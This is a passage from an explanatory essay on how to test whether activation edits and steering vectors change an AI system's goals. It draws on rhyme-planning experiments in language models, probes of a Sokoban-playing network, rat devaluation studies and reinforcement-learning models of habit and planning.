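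Maar and colleagues traced this effect to two of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. They copied the two heads' activations from a steered run into an unsteered one. At four points where the steered and unsteered lines diverged, this reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering's effect on the next word. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they mostly influence word choice near the end of the second line. The model therefore seems to rebuild a closing phrase more often than a whole line.

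### The regeneration test

A line may change without becoming better suited to its new rhyme. To test for this, Maar and colleagues took each second line and deleted its last word. They also deleted the first line, so that nothing showed which rhyme the poem required. The model then completed what was left. In the example above, it would continue from "And stood for years, enduring sun and".

Suppose that lines written under steering toward "rain" lead back to a word with that rhyme 30 times in 100, compared with 4 times in 100 for lines written for other rhymes. The steering must then have changed the earlier words to suit the new rhyme. If both figures were 4, the steering would have replaced only the last word.

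In all 23 models, ordinary, unsteered lines led to their intended rhyme more often than lines written for a different rhyme did. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to theirs, so the steps in between appear to meet the criterion.

Many words that rhyme with "night" are about light and darkness, so a vector made from lines ending in them probably carries some of their meaning as well as their sound. That meaning could bias the model toward writing about lamps and stars, and it would then often produce lines that end naturally in "light" without preparing for any rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, the steered and unsteered rates matched closely for each group of rhymes, so one or two groups with a common theme probably didn't produce the whole effect. A more direct check would be whether a vector made from lines ending in "lamp", "glow" and "dawn" also produces lines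 that lead to "light".

A similar experiment had a less encouraging result. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that redescribe a layer's activity as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment. They found features for particular rhyme sounds at the end of the first line, then turned down the old sound and turned up a new one. In the larger models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Without steering, the best of these models rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time.

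Steering also changed the earlier words in the line, but those changes didn't seem to help the model reach the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original line and the steered line, then had the model finish each while they kept steering toward the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme about equally often from either line.

Differences in method can explain the apparent conflict between the two results. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and the steering on, so the model still had information about the rhyme and could find a word to fit whichever line it had. Maar and colleagues removed both, so even a slight lean toward a rhyme in the remaining words would show. Their test is closer to the criterion above, which requires an unedited system. Hanna and Ameisen's test is a better guide to how much the preparation matters in practice. It seems to matter little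 for Qwen models of this size, although they saw a slight trend in the expected direction in the two largest models.

### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

Preparation is hard to measure in poems because there are many ways to reach a rhyme. Grammar allows much less freedom, so a model that is going to answer "eye" must first write "an", while one that is going to answer "heart" must first write "a".

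Maar and colleagues chose pairs of nouns like these and wrote questions that suggested one noun or the other, and neutral questions that either noun could answer. They made a vector from the difference between the two sets of suggestive questions and added it at one position near the end of a new question. Steering toward a noun made all 23 models answer with it more often, and the articles changed to match. But when a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward the other produced that other noun much less often than questions suggesting it did.

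The article is also the first word of the answer, so the vector could directly make "an" more likely in a way that has nothing to do with eyes. The model would then have to choose a noun that begins with a vowel to fit the article.

To see which comes first, the team ran a small experiment on Gemma 3 27B with questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. The model continued from "Now there", so it had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. On the keys question, steering toward the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of runs and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the wrong verb alone was not enough to produce the wrong number.

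The average effects are much weaker. On questions whose answer was 3, steering toward 1 changed the verb in 9.4 per cent of cases and the number in 9.0 per cent. There were ten test questions for each answer, so if the question about the keys was one of them, it accounts for almost all of the change in verbs. On questions whose answer was 1, steering toward 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8 per cent of cases but never produced the answer 3. A bias toward a verb would also change the verb without changing the answer.

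Hanna and Ameisen have better evidence that the noun can determine the article. They gave Qwen 3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an", as "accountant" requires, and the smallest models always wrote "a". Where a model failed, multiplying its "accountant" features by five made "an" much more likely, whereas multiplying random features didn't help.

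They then repeated the edit while freezing all the other features, so that the "accountant" features could affect the next word only directly. Most of the benefit disappeared, so much of the influence of the "accountant" features had run through separate features for choosing an article. The same edits had almost no effect where the right article was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default and don't need a plan to do so.

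### Readable at the line break but not used

A model that chooses a rhyme in advance might store it at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for stored rhymes in 14 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations at different positions. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break was clearly more accurate than one at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In most of the smaller Qwen and Llama models, the line-break probe had no clear advantage.

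Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They ran a model on two first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at one position from the second run into the first. If the model relied on that position, its second line should rhyme with "fear". The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui copied every layer at once.

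| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. Around its 30th layer, the rhyme word stopped mattering much and the line break mattered instead, with five attention heads moving most of the information from one to the other. The other models kept relying on the rhyme word, even when a probe could decode the rhyme at the line break. The rates are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of first lines, but the contrast at the line break is too large to be explained by that imprecision.

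Ma and Rui's measurements mostly agree with those of Maar and colleagues, who nonetheless concluded that planning is present in models from 1 billion parameters up. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, and Ma and Rui didn't test the second of these. Ma and Rui also repeated their comparison using steering vectors on the largest model of each family and got the same pattern.

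They also measured different things. Ma and Rui counted final rhymes and didn't check whether the earlier words had changed to suit them, so their results aren't evidence against the regeneration test. A model could prepare for its rhyme by looking back at "brick" as it chooses each word, without storing a chosen rhyme at the line break. The disagreement is instead about what an edit to the last word of the first line shows.

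### A new rhyme or a misread first line

A belief edit might leave the model trying to rhyme with the first line but make it wrong about which word the line ended with. The regeneration test can't rule this out, because a model that wrongly takes the line to end in "pain" will prepare for "rain" just as a model with a new goal would.

For most of the models, this is the better explanation. Steering at the last word usually worked best in the lower layers, which still represent the word the network has read. Some of Ma and Rui's successful edits came even earlier. In one, they replaced the activations for "bliss" with those for "joy" near the start of the network, and the model ended its next line with "toy". An edit that early does little more than swap one input word for another.

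The change from "rabbit" to "habit" is harder to explain this way. Both words rhyme with "grab it", so a mistake about the sound of the first line wouldn't make one more likely than the other. Maar and colleagues tried a comparable edit on open models, using a first line that ended in "tight" and steering toward either "night" or "light". They could shift the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. Even these figures may overstate the edit's effect on the choice of word itself, because they made the vectors from first lines that strongly suggested "night" or "light", and a change of subject could have caused some of the shift.

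Edits at the line break are a less clear case. In one sample output from Maar and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B was edited at the line break to favour words like "core". After a line ending in "brick", it wrote one ending in "yore", then an explanation that "brick" and "fore" rhyme. The model evidently still had access to the first line's last word. But this is only one output, and the model may have represented the right word but the wrong sound to match.

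A systematic version would keep the edit in place and ask the model to name the last word of the first line. If the model gave a word that wasn't there, the edit changed its representation of the text. If it gave the right word but still wrote toward a different rhyme, the edit acted later, on the model's representation of the sound the poem required or on its choice of ending.

Moving the edit into prose would help separate those last two, because prose doesn't require rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen did something close to this. In some couplets, they had found features that promoted a particular rhyme word before it was due. They amplified these features while Qwen models continued the openings of 100 children's stories. The models often wrote the word, and the larger models were more likely to build a suitable phrase around it, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream".

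A mistaken belief about a rhyme can't explain that. The result is still modest evidence of a chosen end, because the effect depended on how strongly the model was steered and only a small minority of couplets used such features. "In the night" is also a stock phrase, which a model might produce as a unit without working back from "night".

### A longer route to the same target

An experimenter can also edit the steps and check whether the end stays the same. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network that plays Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The network learned from rewards alone, without a built-in simulator of the game.

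Bush and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations at each square to predict whether the player would step onto the square again, and from which direction, and whether a box would be pushed off it, and which way. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never. Together, the predictions across the board traced routes for the player and routes from boxes to targets. The probes did far better than probes trained only on the board, so the activations contained something the network had worked out.

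Because each answer has its own list of probe weights, the researchers could use those weights as steering vectors. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to a target. Without edits, the network took the short option. To make the network send a box along the long route, they added the "never" vector at every square of the short route and, at the box's starting square, a direction vector pointing along the long route. They kept the "never" vectors on throughout but dropped the direction vector once the box had moved. They edited the player's path in the same way.

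They counted an edit as successful only if the network took the long option and still solved the level. Edits to the third of its three layers succeeded in 98.8 per cent of cases for the player's path and 80.6 per cent for the box's route, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for random vectors of similar size. The 27.8 per cent is an average over five sets of random vectors whose success rates varied widely, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short path can divert the player from it. The results for boxes are therefore the more convincing comparison. Box edits to the first layer were much less effective, succeeding in 56.2 per cent of cases, compared with 31.5 per cent for random vectors.

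The direction vector specified only the first step of the long route, and the network supplied the rest. When the researchers read its plan again four moves into a level, the new route was there. This was a plan edit, because the network rebuilt its steps around a different beginning but kept the same end. Every success left all four boxes on targets, which was already the network's goal.

Part of the edit does resemble a region bias, because the "never" vectors discourage the network from using certain squares. Leaving them out made the edits less successful, much more so for the player's path than for boxes. Much of the effect on the player may therefore come from making the short path unattractive, so that the network takes another route to its old goal. The vectors might even act like imaginary walls, which would make this a belief edit. When Bush and colleagues added real walls during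 a level, the network often found a new route too. One could test this by editing only the player's path. If the network still plans to push boxes across the marked squares, the vectors aren't acting like walls.

Another set of levels shows even more clearly that the network kept its old goal after an edit. Each level had a box beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target at the far end. The network usually pushed the first box onto the near target, which sealed the corridor and made the level impossible. Without extra time to compute before its first move, it solved none of the 200 levels. Adding a vector that pointed the first box out of the way, or the player into the corridor, gave the network a better plan for the same goal, and it solved levels it would otherwise have failed.

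### Sending a box to a different target

Nobody in these experiments edited which target the network planned to push a box to. That edit would bring the Sokoban work much closer to testing a goal edit, and the network seems well suited to such a test. Bush and colleagues saw it extend routes backward from targets as well as forward from boxes. They also saw it first plan to push two boxes to the same target, then send one elsewhere.

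The experiment would need levels in which a box could go to either of two targets, A and B, and the unedited network chooses A. The route to B should first lead away from it, so that a push in B's general direction won't get the box there. Reflecting and rotating each level would cancel out any preference for one side of the board.

The existing probes read the direction of each push, so the researcher would first have to train a new probe to read which target a box will end up on, and compare it with a probe given only the board. The researcher would then use the new probe's weights to make a vector for "B instead of A" and add it at the box's square, without editing the squares along either route. If the edit works, the old probes should show a complete new route to B on the unedited squares, and the player should walk to the correct side of the box to begin pushing.

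If another box is already heading for B, the network should send that box to A instead, since B will be taken. Such a switch would be good evidence against a simple bias in how the network moves the first box, but not against a plan edit, because redirecting the first box toward B would create the same conflict.

To tell a new target from a new route, the researcher can wait until the network has planned a route to B, then block that route with a wall, leaving another way to B and an easy way to A. If the edit changed only the route, nothing favors B once that route is blocked, so the network should often go back to A. If the edit made B the box's target, the network should look for the other way to B. As with any detour test, the researcher should also test the unedited network, using levels where it chooses B by itself.

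Even a complete success would leave the network's larger goal untouched, because any box may go on any target. Changing that goal would mean making the network push a box onto a bare square of floor and leave it there while a real target is still empty. But an edit that produced this behavior might only have made the network represent the bare square as a target. To check, the researcher could train another probe to detect where the network represents targets, then compare the edited network with an unedited one playing a level that has a real target on that square. If the probe finds a target at that square in both networks, the edit probably changed how the network represents the board and left its goal of putting boxes on targets intact.

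## Testing the response to changes in value and consequence

A detour test changes the route to a target. An experimenter can also leave the route open and change how much the system wants the target, or whether its action still brings the target about. Someone who buys coffee from the same kiosk every morning should stop if coffee begins to make her ill or if her office starts giving it away. If she keeps queuing, she is probably prompted more by passing the kiosk than by wanting the coffee.

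The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned these expectations into two criteria in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). An animal's action is goal-directed if it depends on a belief that the action causes the outcome and on a desire for that outcome. Changing the belief or the desire should change the action accordingly.

A lot of behaviour that looks purposeful fails the first criterion. Hershberger built a runway in which a food bowl retreated from a chick twice as fast as the chick approached, and moved toward the chick when the chick backed away. The chicks kept running at the bowl and got the food only about 30 per cent of the time. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away*, describe a pigeon with a similar problem. It had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld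 the food whenever it pecked. The signal stopped predicting food, so the pecking faded. Not pecking brought the food back, which made the signal attractive again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

### Making the food unpleasant

To test the desire criterion, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food (*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, 1981). The rats also received another kind of food regardless of what they did.

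Next, away from the lever, the researchers made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, which gave them an aversion to it. For the experimental group this was the food they had worked for, and for the control group it was the free food. Both groups had therefore been ill and developed an aversion, and they differed only in whether the lever had produced the food they now disliked.

Finally, the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything. The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control rats. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference in pressing didn't come from one food having become more disgusting than the other.

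The test works only because pressing the lever delivers no food. If pressing had produced the nauseating food, each press would have punished the rat, and punishment suppresses habits too. Balleine notes in *Corticostriatal Intrusions* that rats pressing out of habit adjust quickly once a press delivers something noxious. Without food in the test, a rat that presses less must be combining two things it learned separately: that the lever goes with this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

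Withholding the food also makes both groups gradually stop pressing, so the difference between them shrinks as the test goes on. Watson, O’Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that the choice of time window can bias the result.

These experiments are often small. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, used 16 thirsty rats that had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Immediately after a single session with the sugar water, eight rats got an injection that made them ill. The other eight got the same injection six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, in a 30-minute test without sugar water, the rats injected immediately performed the second action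 less often than the others did, but performed the first just as often.

In a follow-up experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after the illness did cut back on the first action, which suggests that it was not a habit. Balleine and colleagues think a rat has to experience the food as unpleasant before its new value can affect the early steps, while a more automatic process, driven by expecting the food, controls the last step. Other experiments have found devaluation effects without the extra taste, so this requirement may not be general.

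Rats that learn to work for sugar water while hungry don't change their behaviour when they become thirsty, unless they have already drunk it while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson also warn that an experimenter who assumed thirst would make the sugar water more desirable could wrongly conclude that the rats had no goal, when thirst hadn't changed how much they wanted it.

It is easier to put people off a food. *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* describes a task in which participants tilt a vending machine one way for chocolates and the other way for crackers. The experimenters then show them, for example, that the chocolates are infested with cockroaches. Because each person has two actions to choose from, the experimenters can distinguish a specific loss of interest in chocolate from a general loss of interest in the machine.

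### Breaking the link between pressing and food

To test the belief criterion, an experimenter leaves the food as attractive as ever and changes what pressing does. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of the link between an action $A$ and an outcome $O$:

$$\Delta P = P(O \mid A) - P(O \mid \text{no } A)$$

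Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10 per cent of the short periods in which it presses, and never otherwise, so $\Delta P$ is 0.1. If the experimenter starts dropping free pellets into 10 per cent of the periods without a press, $\Delta P$ falls to zero, and the rat gets as much food by resting as by pressing. If free pellets arrive in 20 per cent of those periods, $\Delta P$ is −0.1, and pressing reduces the amount of food the rat gets on average. Adding free pellets in this way is called contingency degradation. Goal-directed pressing should decline when $\Delta P$ reaches zero, and Balleine expects it to decline even faster when $\Delta P$ is negative.

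Food must keep arriving while the rat learns the new relationship. That makes the results harder to interpret, because free food also fills the rat up and gives it something else to do. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* deals with part of the problem by measuring pressing in ten trials without food, before and after three days of free rewards. Another precaution is to train two actions for two foods and give away only one of the foods. Balleine reports that goal-directed animals cut back on the action that earned the now-free food and keep up the other one. A rat that was merely full or distracted would have no reason to treat the two actions differently.

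### Rats that pass only one test

Balleine also reports that damage to any one of three connected brain regions made rats insensitive to both kinds of change. Other damage can remove one sensitivity and leave the other intact, so it is useful to run both tests. In 1998, Balleine and Dickinson reported that rats with lesions in the insular cortex, a region involved in taste, still adjusted when food stopped depending on their actions but not when the food lost its value. It seems these rats knew what the lever did but could not recall what the food was now worth.

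A drug produced the opposite pattern in *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*. The researchers gave rats MK-801, which interferes with memory, when reactivating the rats' memory of the lever. The treated rats still responded to a change in the food's value, but they seemed insensitive to a change in the contingency between pressing and food. Perhaps they approached the lever because it signalled food, which would make the lever less attractive once the food was devalued. Their pressing would then fall even though they no longer represented it as a way to get food.

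An edited network could pass a devaluation test for the same reason. If an edit makes the agent approach anything associated with X, devaluing X may make the agent approach those things less, even though it does not know how to bring X about.

### Other reasons for failing to adjust

Moderately trained actions in rats are typically sensitive to devaluation and extensively trained ones aren't, so many researchers treat insensitivity as the mark of a habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found that rats were sensitive after 16 training sessions and insensitive after 31, but also insensitive after 2 and after 8. When the researchers offered a familiar lever and a new one, the rats with 31 sessions clearly preferred the familiar lever, and the least trained rats didn't. Two sessions seem unlikely to have produced a habit, particularly one that didn't distinguish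 between levers.

In people, even the usual effect of long training is hard to reproduce. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, taught 74 students to press a left or right foot pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist on that side. One group of 36 practised twice with each of three signals, and the other 38 practised 33 times with each. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. In nine test trials, the students who had practised more were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had become useless.

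Four more experiments failed in the same way. Two were attempts to repeat the only published demonstration of the effect in people, which had compared one day of training with three in 31 participants. A few days of pressing keys is far less practice than years of reaching for the same light switch, so these failures are better evidence about laboratory tasks than about whether people have habits. Still, they mean that nobody can assume a long-trained response is a habit without testing it.

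The test is also open to objection because researchers infer a habit when they find no difference between responses for a valued and a devalued outcome. Watson and colleagues point out that researchers might also find no difference because the subject is confused or hasn't learned the task yet, or because the experiment is too small to detect one. Averages can also mislead in the other direction. In one study they discuss, about two thirds of the participants responded equally often for a food they wanted and one they didn't, but the remaining third adjusted enough to make the whole group look goal-directed.

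Even real insensitivity may come from a broken goal-directed process rather than a strong habit. Balleine describes evidence for both causes in rats. Switching off the dorsomedial striatum, which supports goal-directed action, makes an action insensitive at once, without the repetition that builds a habit. Switching off the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum, which supports habits, makes an overtrained action sensitive again. De Wit and colleagues suspect that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder do badly on devaluation tests because their goal-directed control is faulty, not because they form habits too readily. Similarly, an edit that damages a network's planning would make any behaviour look habitual.

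Alternatively, the system may have chosen a whole sequence of actions for its outcome and then run the sequence without checking. Watson and colleagues give the example of a driver who plans to stop at the dry cleaner's on the way but drives straight to work on autopilot. If so, the tester should look for sensitivity at the start of the sequence. The same applies to a language-model agent that writes ten commands at once and then executes them. If the tester reveals at the fourth command that the outcome is worthless, the agent can't respond until the tenth has run, so the tester should reveal this before the agent writes any commands.

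Positive evidence of a habit, such as a response that appears with one cue and not another, would be better. But goal-directed actions can depend on cues too. In one experiment in *Stimulus control of habits*, rats chose their response according to the cue and were still sensitive to devaluation.

### Stored values, predictive maps and planning

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, explains more precisely how a system could adjust to one change and not to another. Suppose a left door leads to a red room and then to a box of 10 coins, and a right door leads to a blue room and then to a box of 1 coin. With practice, any competent learner will choose the left door.

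The experimenter now puts the learner directly into the coloured rooms, so that it never passes through the doors, and lets it discover a change. In one version, the boxes have swapped contents. In the other, the boxes have the same contents as before but the rooms have swapped boxes, so the red room now leads to the single coin. Both changes make the right door the better choice.

Gershman and colleagues described two of the possible learners, a habitual system and a planning system. The habitual system, which researchers call model-free, relies on stored values. It hasn't used the doors since the change, so it still has 10 stored for the left door and 1 for the right, and it goes left in both versions. The planning system, which researchers call model-based, goes right in both.

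Between these is a learner with a predictive map, or successor representation. It stores how often each starting point has led to each later place, $M(s,s')$, separately from what each place is worth, $R(s')$, and multiplies them:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

For the left door, $M$ is 1 for the first box and 0 for the second. If the contents swap, the first box is worth 1 and the second 10, so the left door's value falls at once to $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 10 = 1$, the right door's rises to 10, and the learner switches doors. If the rooms swap boxes instead, the first box is still worth 10. The learner has updated its predictions for the red room, but not for the left door, which it hasn't used since the swap, so it still values the left door at 10 and goes the wrong way.

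| Learner | Choice after the boxes swap contents | Choice after the rooms swap boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) |
| Predictive map | Right | Left (wrong) |
| Full planning | Right | Right |

Momennejad and colleagues ran an experiment with this structure on people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). Participants learned two chains of states, experienced a change in the later states without revisiting the first ones, and then chose which starting state they preferred. Their preferences shifted more after a change in rewards than after a change in transitions. Neither stored values alone nor full planning can explain this, because stored values wouldn't adjust to either change and full planning should have handled both equally well. A pure predictive map doesn't fit because participants did adjust somewhat to changed transitions.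 Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people probably combine a predictive map with some planning or mental replay.

*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) linked these ways of learning to the devaluation test. Ninety people repeatedly chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its own coin box 70 per cent of the time and to the other picture's box 30 per cent of the time. When a choice leads to the less likely box and earns a coin, a person relying on stored values tends to repeat the choice because it was rewarded, while a planner tends to switch to the other picture because it leads to that box more often.

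Participants played this game for gold coins and for silver ones, paying a cent for each choice. After 200 trials, the researchers stopped showing the results and announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, so any more of those coins would be worth nothing. People who had planned more during the game did better on this devaluation test, in which they had to stop playing for the worthless coins. The strength of their stored-value learning, the tendency to repeat choices that had paid off, made no detectable difference.

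Stored values aren't quite the same as habits. Watson and colleagues discuss a proposal that habits come from repetition alone, whereas a system that picks the action with the highest stored value is still guided by value, even if that value is out of date.

The predictive map is the most difficult case when testing an edit, because a network that used one could adopt a new goal and pass a devaluation test, but then fail as soon as its actions led to different outcomes.

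### Testing an edited network

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run either test on an edited network. The closest experiment is by Arghal and colleagues, who removed a locked door and left an unedited language model with a useless key. There are also older simulations of rats. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a simulated agent earns a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then visiting the food tray, until the food's value changes to −1. But that agent has separate habit and planning processes by design, so it can't show whether training produces anything similar in a network.

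A version for a language-model agent could use two buttons, a red one that delivers blue tokens and a green one that delivers yellow tokens. Either token buys the same prize. In the softmax formula from earlier, each token adds 3 to the exponent of the button that delivers it, so the agent presses the two buttons equally often. After an edit meant to make the agent pursue blue tokens, it presses the red button 88 per cent of the time.

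The edit may have added 2 either to the worth of blue tokens or to the red button itself, regardless of what the button delivers. The table gives the probability that the agent presses red under each account, assuming it plans fully and knows about each change.

| Change after the edit | Edit made blue tokens worth more | Edit favoured the red button |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Blue tokens no longer buy anything | 0.27 | 0.27 |
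| The red button delivers nothing | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| The buttons swap tokens | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The obvious devaluation test, telling the agent that blue tokens buy nothing, doesn't separate the two accounts. It removes the 3 that the tokens were worth before the edit, but the edit still adds 2. Someone who loves stamps for their own sake won't stop collecting them after learning that they have no resale value. Similarly, an agent that the edit had completely retargeted to blue tokens should ignore the news about the prize, and so should an agent with a strong reflex to press red. Carrying on after this kind of devaluation is therefore no evidence against a goal when the edit itself supplies the value.

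Cutting the link works better, but pressing drops whether the edit changed a goal or a bias, because an agent biased toward the red button keeps its old interest in tokens. A tester who saw only the drop from 0.88 to 0.27 could easily mistake a bias for a goal. Swapping the tokens is the clearest test, since an agent that wants blue tokens moves to the green button, while a biased agent stays with the red one. If the tester uses free tokens instead, the agent should lose something with each press, as Gillan's participants did, because otherwise even an agent with the right goal has no reason to stop.

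The other explanations make predictions too:

- If the edit made the agent believe that blue tokens buy a better prize, it will follow them to the green button, just as it would with a new goal. But if it accepts the news that they buy nothing, its presses on red will fall to 0.05 instead of 0.27. An edit that keeps overriding the news would hide this difference.
- An agent with a new plan to collect one blue token first will also follow the swap, then lose interest once it has the token.
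- A reflex to the sight of the red button gives the same figures as the bias for as long as the button is in view.
- General impairment can't explain the results, because it wouldn't create an 88 per cent preference between two equally good buttons.

An agent that relied entirely on stored values would stay at 0.88 in every row, whatever the edit had done. So, as with a detour test, the tester should first run the swap on the unedited agent, using a token it already prefers, to check that it can pass.

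To devalue what the edit supplied, the tester needs to change the agent's attitude to the tokens themselves. Adams and Dickinson's design suggests one way to do this. The tester makes two copies of the edited agent and trains each in rooms without buttons, penalising one copy for picking up blue tokens and the other for picking up yellow ones. Both copies then return to the buttons with their weights frozen. If the copy that learned to avoid blue tokens presses the red button less than the other copy does, what it learned about the tokens has affected its button pressing. Any general damage from the training should affect both copies about equally.

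A quicker method is to compute a steering vector from situations where the agent receives blue tokens with no buttons nearby, then subtract it when the agent chooses a button. This might hide the tokens from the agent instead of making them less attractive, as subtracting the cheese vector seems to have hidden the cheese. Asking the agent to name the tokens in front of it would help rule that out.

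With either method, it's worth offering both kinds of token free before the test. Gillan and colleagues did this by giving participants four seconds to collect as many coins as they liked from a mixed display. If the agent still takes blue tokens when they are free, the devaluation has failed, and its button presses can't show whether it responds to a change in value.

The tester should hide the result of each press during the test. An agent with frozen weights cannot learn the way a rat does, but a language model can still learn from earlier results in its text and stop pressing for that reason.

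The maze-solving mouse is harder to test because nobody can tell it that cheese is now worthless. A tester could train a copy to avoid cheese in a small open room and see which way it turns at junctions in ordinary mazes. If it still headed for distant cheese and turned away only on the last step, its earlier turns would not depend on what the cheese was worth to it on arrival.

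## Testing whether the change lasts across situations and time

An agent that follows its blue tokens from one button to the other has passed a demanding test, but only in one room and with the edit still in place. It may behave differently in another room, after an interruption, or once the researcher stops intervening. People use "persistence" to mean that an edit's effect lasts through any one of these changes, but it can last through one and not the others.

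An edit has breadth if it works in many situations. A system shows resumption if it returns to its pursuit after an interruption or a failure, which is close to what Nagel and other philosophers of biology meant by persistence. A change has durability if it remains after the edit stops. Someone who wants a taxi after a party shows resumption, because she hails another when the first drives past, but not durability, because the wish is gone by morning. A supermarket trolley with a bad wheel has all three properties, since it pulls left in every aisle, does so again after a shove to the right, and will still do so next month.

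Persistence alone is poor evidence of a goal, because biases and especially habits also last. A test of persistence helps only if it shows whether the outcome or the movement stays the same when the situation changes.

### Edits held in place and edits made once

Because the maze network has no memory, Mini's team had to repeat their edit at every step. An edit at one step directly changes only that move, and it affects later moves only if it leaves the mouse in a different place from where it would have been.

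Suppose a route has five junctions, the unedited mouse turns correctly at each with probability 0.5, and the edit raises this to 0.9. If the researcher holds the edit in place throughout, the mouse gets all five turns right with probability $0.9^5 = 0.59$. If the researcher makes the edit only at the first junction, the probability is $0.9 \times 0.5^4 = 0.056$, not much better than the 0.031 with no edit. But if the network could adopt a target from that single edit and retain it, the probability would again be near 0.59. Comparing results with no edit, a single edit and a sustained edit therefore shows how well the network maintains the change on its own.

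Networks with memory can partly sustain a change after the edit ends. The Sokoban network kept pushing a box along the new route after the researchers removed the vector that had set that route, and in language models, an edit at one token affected a whole line of verse.

An edit to a language model's activations can keep affecting its output in two ways. Later positions can attend to the altered activations stored at the edited position, or the model can continue from the text it has written since the edit. To find out which, a researcher can stop the run and give only the text to an unedited copy, which computes all its activations from scratch. If the copy keeps pursuing the target, the text is enough to sustain the pursuit. Otherwise, the pursuit depended on the stored activations.

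### Whether a goal that needs constant support is a goal

The definition used here sets no condition on how long a goal lasts or what keeps it in place, so a target can be the system's goal even if it vanishes when the researcher stops intervening, though some people would disagree. For example, a patient on steroid tablets may be ravenous until the course ends, but until then she is really looking for food and will go to the shop if the fridge is empty.

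Language-model agents usually get their goals in much the same way. A developer writes the goal into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text, and the model rereads them at every step. The unedited mouse also depends on constant support. It has no memory, so it needs the picture of the cheese to renew its pursuit before each move. If a goal had to last without outside help, the mouse would never have had one to edit.

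The argument against counting a held edit as a change of goal is that the researcher keeps the target in place for the mouse. Suppose someone carries the edited mouse off its route and it makes its way back. Under a held edit, this shows that the mouse can reach the corner from a new place, but not that it kept the corner as its target in the meantime, because the edit supplied the target again at the next step. A held edit also can't change in response to experience, whereas the patient stops looking for food once she has eaten.

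The argument from the definition seems right that a held edit can produce a goal, provided the network and the edit together pass the tests for new routes and changed consequences. But the objection seems right that the goal then belongs to the combined system. To claim that the network alone has the goal, a researcher would have to make the edit only once, without holding it in place, or change the weights.

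### What a reliable steering vector would do

Developers hope that a steering vector will work on every prompt, but the obvious measure, its average effect, does not show whether it does. A vector that raises some behaviour by 10 percentage points on average may raise it by 10 points on every prompt, or it may raise it by 30 points on 60 per cent of prompts and lower it by 20 points on the other 40 per cent.

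Percentages also exaggerate the unevenness, because the same push matters more where a choice was close. It is better to compare odds. For two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in situation $s$, the shift in log-odds is

$$\Delta(s) = \log\frac{\pi'(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi'(a_2 \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi(a_2 \mid s)},$$

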